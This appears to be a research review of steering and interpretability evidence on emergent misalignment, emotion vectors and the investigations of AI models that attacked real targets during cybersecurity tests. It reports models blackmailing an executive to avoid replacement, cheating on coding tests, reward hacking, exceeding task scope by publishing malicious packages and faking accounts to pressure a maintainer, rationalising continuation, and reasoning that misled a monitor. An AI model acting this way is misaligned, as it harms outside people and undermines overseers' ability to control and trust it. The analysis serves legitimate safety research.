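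Their strictest comparison kept the same pairs of examples but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the positive one. Four of 320 shuffled directions beat the real one, so the real direction failed the test they had set in advance (adjusted *p* = 0.016, with a threshold of 0.01). But shuffling often left much of the original direction in place. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat it were all above 0.8, so the failure is weak evidence against the label.

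*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) has a clearer example of a direction that has a larger effect than a random one, even though the effect isn't specific to that direction. In a Qwen model, a vector built for a particular word task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of the same size. Three non-random comparison directions had even larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

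Steering a feature at several strengths can show that its label fits only some of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with a latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When they added the latent at medium strength, the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher. At twice that strength, the disclaimers were gone. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but steering a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B switched that model's answers cleanly from disclaimers to a collective "we".

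Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common coherence checks for loops and abnormal length missed damage in some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual. If steering removes a harmful behavior, passing these checks therefore doesn't establish that the rest of the model still works.

Steering often works less well on new prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. When Luo and colleagues used independent data, the shift in preference between answers carried over in Qwen, but the effect on accuracy didn't in any setting they had selected.

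### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the main test case for labels like these, because the models' answers make it tempting to say that training has turned them evil. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

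*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Secure code did not have the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for a security course. The course example is a useful control because the code is nearly identical and only the apparent intention differs. The comparison suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant who would write such code, but it does not show what changed inside the model.

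*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used steering to test which internal changes make GPT-4o misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. OpenAI's researchers recorded the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. Of about 2.1 million SAE latents, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most and steered the original model with each. For each of the 40 latents with the strongest effects, they then tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. From these, they identified the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

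The researchers named the latents last, and called the strongest one "toxic persona", partly because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules, and its peak activity separated these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This supports the word "persona" better than the steered answers do. Those answers sounded like a comic-book villain, but the researchers had selected the latent for producing bad answers.

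The study used several good controls, including positive and negative steering, a range of strengths, a limit on incoherence, and models trained on different kinds of bad data. Its main results don't include a comparison with random directions of equal size. Selecting ten latents from 1,000 also favors those that scored well by luck, though luck would not explain why the same latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's later study of latents behind misaligned answers compared its candidates with random latents.

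Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction without an SAE by taking the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. According to the OpenAI paper's summary of their results, adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. They also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

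This is strong evidence that different kinds of bad training data affect the model in a similar way. Nadaf also found that three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had shifted in nearly the same direction. Their similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. But a shared direction could represent many things, including recklessness, contempt for the user or a willingness to break rules.

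### Is the direction a persona?

According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in other situations, so the model does too.

OpenAI's researchers found a reason training would do this. When they added the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o, the bad answers in the training data became easier for the model to predict, and almost all the sets of good answers became harder to predict. Training on bad answers would therefore reward the model for making the latent more active. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had trained by rewarding bad answers also wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona".

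Other results fit less well with the idea of a single evil character. Adding the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in quite the same way as a model steered with a single latent. The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The latent's activity may be an early warning, but that amount of activity can't be enough by itself to produce misaligned answers.

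In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models (two Gemma, one Llama and one Qwen). The models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. To separate the effect of the harm from that of the topic, the researchers compared each model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field.

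They then chose 126 latents because their labels suggested a connection with safety topics such as jailbreaks or manipulation. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to a harmless model. A latent they named "harmful jailbreak persona" had the strongest effect, making 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning that model.

Vetter and colleagues chose latents by label before steering them, which tested whether the labels were informative. In three of the models, steering the chosen latents at their best strengths made an average of 2.2% to 4.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.06% to 0.2% for random latents that fine-tuning had also made more active. The labels were therefore informative, but most latents with suspicious labels did not cause misalignment.

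The latents that did cause misalignment had varied effects. On the same prompt, one in Gemma 2 produced boasts about ruling the world, another produced rigid rules about gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization. Subtracting the strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 from the fine-tuned models also did not consistently restore good behavior. A latent can therefore cause misalignment when steered even if fine-tuning did not rely on it.

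Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for texts that activated these latents. Many were about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on the texts did not produce coherent misalignment. The researchers also had a language model write questions and answers based on such texts. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning on questions and answers based on random pages. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, training on texts about villains isn't enough, because the training data has to present the assistant as a villain.

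Nadaf tested whether a persona direction already exists in a harmless model, before the bad training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was given identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same word for word, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf summarized them as a subspace, a small set of directions. About 82% of it lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, which makes style an unlikely explanation.

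Nadaf fixed this subspace before doing any harmful fine-tuning, then compared it with random ones:

| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout harmful fine-tuning (27.7% misaligned without this) | 0.0% misaligned | 27.5% misaligned |
| Remove it only when the fine-tuned model answers | About a third less misalignment | Almost no change |
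| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment |

When Nadaf added the subspace at increasing strengths, the rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. This is some of the best evidence for the persona account, because the subspace was labeled before it was tested and it passed tests in both directions.

The removal result is seriously limited because removing the subspace also eliminated the bad advice the model was being trained to give. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from portraying any bad character. The two results aren't independent, because Nadaf measured both with the same grades. The random subspace had the same number of directions but probably accounted for less of the model's normal activity, so removing it would be less likely to have an effect. All of this evidence also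 comes from one model.

Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code in an educational context. The first step of training pushed harder toward misalignment when the code had no educational purpose, as the persona account predicts, but the effect was small and the answers didn't show the same difference.

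*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes emergent misalignment to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's researchers saw similar results in a version of GPT-4o that never received safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

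The paper proposes a way to distinguish a collapse of the personas from a shift toward a harmful character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in different personas as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct and stable, the shift could not depend on a collapse.

Some measured misalignment may need no special explanation. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded one set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humor, 4.5% were. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence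 that a model has taken on a villainous persona, though the much higher rates from steering are harder to dismiss.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that bad training data strengthens directions the model already had, and that some of these directions concern who is speaking. They provide much less support for the idea that the model contains one evil persona that fine-tuning switches on.

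### Emotion concepts and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied a similar approach to emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

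The labels therefore existed before anyone tested harmful behavior. The researchers also checked whether the emotion vectors responded to meaning or just to emotional words. In one test, a user says, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." The vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the other words stayed the same.

For the blackmail test, Claude played an email assistant at a company. It learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. They steered with vectors about 5% as long as a typical activation:

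| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The same pattern appeared on coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70% of the time with it added. Going from subtracting the "calm" vector to adding it lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one run with the "desperate" vector added, the written reasoning contained no obvious signs of desperation, so a reader might not have suspected the cause.

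Comparisons with other emotions reveal more about the label than comparisons with random directions would. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate, so negative emotion in general does not explain the effect. Adding a little anger raised the rate, but adding more lowered it because the model told the whole company about the affair, which ruined its chance to blackmail anyone. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The blackmail rate doesn't include this harm, so a lower rate doesn't show that the model is safer.

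The "desperate" vector might encode urgency or pressure to reach a goal instead of desperation, since it makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely as well as "desperate". Steering with a vector from stories about urgent situations without despair would help to distinguish these possibilities. The results for "calm" aren't independent evidence for desperation, because the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely.

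The emotion vectors respond to any character's emotions, so the "desperate" vector also shouldn't be read as a measure of how desperate Claude is. In one blackmail transcript, its activation rose sharply when Claude read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the vectors continuously track the assistant's own emotional state, and they don't claim that the model feels anything. Because they steered throughout the scenario, the added desperation may have changed how Claude interpreted everyone in it.

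Across six versions of the prompt, the vector was more active when blackmail was more common, but this correlation doesn't establish that the vector caused the blackmail in ordinary runs. Subtracting the vector reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 0%, which supports a causal role. But subtraction might also have pushed the activation below its normal range, a problem that also arises with patching. A closer test would replace only the activation's component along the vector with its value from a matched run without the threat.

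### Models with a planted cause

Nobody knows for certain why Claude blackmails someone in a simulated company, so researchers can't check their explanation against a known answer. Auditing games avoid this problem because researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model and therefore know whether the auditors have identified it correctly.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that some teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

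This shows that auditors can sometimes find a cause they don't already know, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Auditors may be able to find a planted objective by searching the text of the training data, without analyzing activations. To measure how much interpretability helps, researchers would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

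Planted causes may also be unusually easy to find. OpenAI's researchers describe several advantages in their own work on emergent misalignment, where they had chosen the bad training data themselves:

- They already knew what the bad behavior was and had prompts that produced it.
- It happened often, and an AI grader could recognize it.
- They could compare the model before and after a short period of fine-tuning.
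- The training was so narrow that misalignment was probably one of the biggest changes inside the model.

To test what would happen without the first of these advantages, they again ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their activity had increased, this time using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 labels could have found them. Two of the ten latents that most affected misalignment ranked outside the top 1,000. To confirm by steering that a latent caused the bad behavior, the researchers still needed to know what that behavior was.

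Vetter and colleagues cite a finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that researchers can read from differences in activations. A flaw that arises during months of varied training might not show up this way, and there may be no similar model without the flaw for comparison. The flaw may also appear so rarely that nobody has a prompt that reliably produces it. And it may lack the out-of-place concept that Karvonen and colleagues suggested makes a planted quirk stand out.

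A fair auditing game would therefore include flaws that emerged from broad training, as well as some models with no planted flaw, to measure how often auditors report a cause that isn't there. Even then, the known answer would cover only part of the explanation. The people who plant a flaw know which data they used, but not which components produce the behavior, because training determines that. An auditor could correctly name the hidden objective and still be wrong about which latent carries it.

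## Investigating real incidents: the Mythos 5 cases

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models had attacked real people or organizations during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had planted a cause, and the investigators could not repeat the attacks on real targets, so they had to work from the transcripts. One of them got the explanation wrong at first.

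### What happened

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In each incident, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

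- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them run by security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target had shut down. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
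- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party after trying and failing to abandon an exercise that it could no longer complete.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. The Record quotes AISI as accepting that its own design choices enabled the incident "to some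 degree".

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In its first account, published on July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation.

If that account were right, the main fix would be to isolate the test environment properly. The account treated what the model wrote as a report of what it believed, though nobody had yet tested whether the stated belief affected the attacks. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and to recklessness, meaning that it kept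 trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Both terms describe patterns in behavior rather than parts of the network.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

### What the model wrote and how it answered questions

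Anthropic's investigators first compared how Mythos 5 interpreted its tool results during the incident with how fresh copies of the model interpreted the same results out of context. During the incident, Mythos 5 described what its tools returned as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly recognized a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of cases. In one of these, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. The fresh copies, shown each result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems.

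The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the original model only volunteered its opinion. They also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and even a careful reader who trusted it would have been slower to conclude that a realistic web page was real. Giving the fresh copies the original instructions along with each result would show how much of the gap comes from the false prompt.

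The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated during this time, so a model that followed the evidence should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

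The model's answers also varied with factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, up from 13% otherwise. When it had admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

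Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That is true if the model has a settled belief to report. A model without one would also contradict itself if it worked out a new answer each time from whatever the question emphasized. Anthropic did find that the wording of its questions changed the answers.

### Resampling edited transcripts

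Anthropic used resampling to find out what affected the attacks. The investigators cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited what came before, and had the model continue many times. Another Claude model simulated the results of further tool calls, and an AI grader judged whether the model still took the harmful action. This is an intervention on the input, like the prompt edits in the shutdown experiments, but it starts in the middle of a long task.

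Researchers resampled Mythos 5 from two points, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to uploading the package. At the second point, cues that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions did not change significantly, and it acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time whether it saw cues of realism, cues of simulation, or neither. In one continuation, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

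By contrast, with a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued along its original route to PyPI, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

These results rule out that Mythos 5 would have stopped as soon as it had doubts, but they don't show that its beliefs had no effect on its actions. For example, it might stop only when it puts the probability that the target is real above 90%. Cues that raise this probability from 5% to 50% would then make it write that the target might be real without changing what it does, while an unambiguous statement that the target is real would stop it. The same rates would appear if the model were indifferent to moderate evidence. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator could strengthen the evidence in small steps and have the model state a probability each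 time. If the model always stops at about the same stated probability, whatever kind of evidence produced it, the threshold explanation gains support.

Another edit added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one of its own turns came after the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

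The reminder may have weakened because it was farther back in the text. The model may also be continuing a pattern, because the edited transcript with three turns in between shows it reading the reminder and then ignoring it three times. Putting unrelated text of the same length between the reminder and the next action would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the model's own conduct.

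The same kind of experiment gave different results for the other models:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within 10 actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model | Real company's details made to look fictitious | Stopped in 0% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning made to begin by saying the target is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% |
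| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It seems to have assumed that it had permission, and evidence against that assumption changed its behavior. So even if Mythos 5 acted because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, that explanation would be wrong for Opus 4.7 and could not account for all the incidents.

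The first row shows why a rate can't explain a single event. The research model stopped at this point in the real incident but rarely did in replays. It may have stopped by luck, or small chances of stopping may add up over many actions. If each block of 10 actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions depend strongly on one another, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

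Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For causal claims, resampling deserves more weight. The July account came from written reasoning, and only the edits tested whether the stated belief made a difference. Resampling also has weaknesses, since invented tool results may be unrealistic and the model continues from a transcript in which it has already misbehaved.

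### Readings of the model's activations

The investigators also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts about the simulation that it didn't write down. One of their tools, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely the model's current activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. A strong match with "perhaps" suggests that the model is in a state that usually leads to "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

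In sentences that described the environment as simulated, uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model wrote no hedging words in these sentences. The difference is small and may not reflect doubt about the internet in particular, because "probably" fits naturally in any sentence that draws a conclusion, even when the writer is certain.

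The other tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. The CHIVE study found that these descriptions almost never connect a cause to a behavior. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, and the NLA described a real one.

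Whether 19% is high depends on how often the NLA would do this when the model is in an actual simulation and has no reason for doubt, and Anthropic doesn't report that comparison. The web page was real and its contents were in the model's context, so the activations could contain "this is a genuine checkout page" as a fact about the text. The NLA could then decode that the page was real even if the model didn't believe it.

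The investigators also ran the NLA on the model's answers to their questions. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) gave a stable signal of rationalization, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a benign reading, that the NLA may just be summarizing the text, since the model really is arguing in these answers that its environment is simulated and would probably continue afterward.

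For the internal research model, the control was the set of answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. The signal appeared in none of these, but it appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. This difference doesn't rule out the benign reading, because the control answers contain no argument for continuing that the NLA could summarize. A better control would be text in which the model argues sincerely and correctly that it is in a simulation.

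Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. That is fair, and perhaps slightly generous to the 19%.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, but did not find a single root cause.

The investigators built 12 scenarios that tended to produce biased reasoning and had an AI grader score the results from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. But several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging up to 5.9. In a separate simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Opus 4.6, which had one of the worst bias scores, did so in 21%. So biased reasoning, as measured here, can't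 by itself explain why Mythos 5 was so much more aggressive. Mythos 5 may also have been more persistent or better at carrying out its plans.

If training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, it would probably have become more common over time. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% to about 2%. Anthropic also searched for episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying the environment was simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training and were concentrated in computer-use tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. On such tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Opus 5 behaved better in most tests, but its late rate was higher, at 0.21%.

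A falling rate makes it less likely that training directly rewarded the behavior, but training could still have caused it. Those tasks were simulations, as were many of the model's other training environments, so the model could have learned to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure. That assumption would do no visible harm until somebody connected the model to the internet.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early environments designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. It trained a second version without these environments and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. After the incidents, Anthropic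 resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint, this time with a broader set of boundary environments. The average bias score fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This is an intervention on training, so it supports the claim that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. Anthropic also says that leaving out the early environments probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment. That is plausible but less certain, because the retrained version used a broader set of environments than the one Anthropic had removed. Even if Anthropic is right, the omission explains why training failed to correct the tendency, but not where it came from.

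Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in training tasks to get a high score, is the main reason models differ in how often they try to escape a sandbox. In a simulated version of another company's incident, a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked an outside service in 38% of runs. None of the ordinary models, including Mythos 5, did so. Training on reward hacks can therefore be enough to produce such attacks, but the experiment provides little evidence about what caused Mythos 5's real attacks.

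### UK AISI's study

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer with a different kind of edit. They edited a compaction summary, the summary of work so far that software periodically substitutes for the model's context during long tasks. They produced this summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it direct questions.

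After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits, though with that sample size the true rate could be as low as about 88%. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% interval about 3% to 31%).

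Three failures under an explicit prohibition are worrying, but the drop from 25 runs to 3 also matters. As in Anthropic's experiment, a plain statement changed the behavior far more than a large amount of evidence did. The edited summary also contradicted itself, because it still listed parts of the attack among the planned next steps. A model resuming from its own notes might follow the plan and pay less attention to the corrections. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that such a prohibition would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message. Removing the attack from the planned steps as well would show how much the old plan contributed.

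The study found that Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The models' answers don't establish that they knew they were harming someone during the task, because the question itself may have prompted them to consider the harm. Across models, the written reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. A model that never considered the maintainer during the task but judged correctly when asked would show the same gap between its reasoning and its answer, without hiding anything.

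Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

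The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to favor the conclusion that lets it continue. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and any wrong answer would have been that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would be a case where the model could continue only if a person was real, because motivated reasoning should then lead it to mistake a simulated person for a real one.

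Their evidence about change over time is stronger. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. An AI grader judged that the tool results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, neutral in 6 and evidence for a link in 1. The model became more confident while the evidence against its claim grew, as also happened in Anthropic's incident.

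### Why newer models did better

Both organizations then tested several models in new simulated exercises. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
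|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest figures in both columns, and the later models did better. The two columns can't be compared with each other because Anthropic's measure is broader and its automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since that model ran out of context space in 153 of 200 runs. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking.

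XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organizations disagree about why newer Claude models improved. Anthropic credits better training. It can cite the retraining experiment and the fall in Opus 5's bias score from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 by the end.

AISI's researchers say they can't separate the effects of better alignment from those of better test detection. A possible alignment test came up in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in that of the newer Claude models. When this happened, the models generally didn't attack. Better test detection could also explain some of Anthropic's evidence, because its bias scores come from simulated scenarios too, and a model may get better at recognizing tests during training.

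A model's suspicions about a test can bias the result in either direction. The test may overstate the danger if the model attacks targets more readily because it believes they are simulated, or understate it if the model behaves better than usual because it believes its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is especially hard to interpret because, in 89% of AISI's runs, its output described its tool results as fabricated.

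Anthropic's replays of the real incidents help to show whether newer models behave better because of training or because they suspect a test, since the transcripts contain real web pages and real companies. On the turn after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. Mythos 5.1 improved more consistently, which favors the training explanation for that model, though a model can suspect a test in a real transcript too. Researchers could help to settle the question by using steering to suppress a direction for "this is an alignment test". If the newer models then attacked no more often, training would be the better explanation, provided that the suppression had worked.

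### Which claims hold up

**Mythos 5 was insensitive to certain evidence.** This is well established for these transcripts. Two organizations studied different incidents and edited different parts of the context. Both found that evidence of real targets changed what the model said much more than what it did, and that explicit statements usually stopped it. The studies aren't fully independent, because the researchers shared findings and both studies used Claude models as graders and versions of the same auditing tool. Any shared grading errors would affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons between conditions.

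METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. No findings from this work had appeared by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, doesn't test the explanations of the incidents because it draws only on Anthropic's August risk report.

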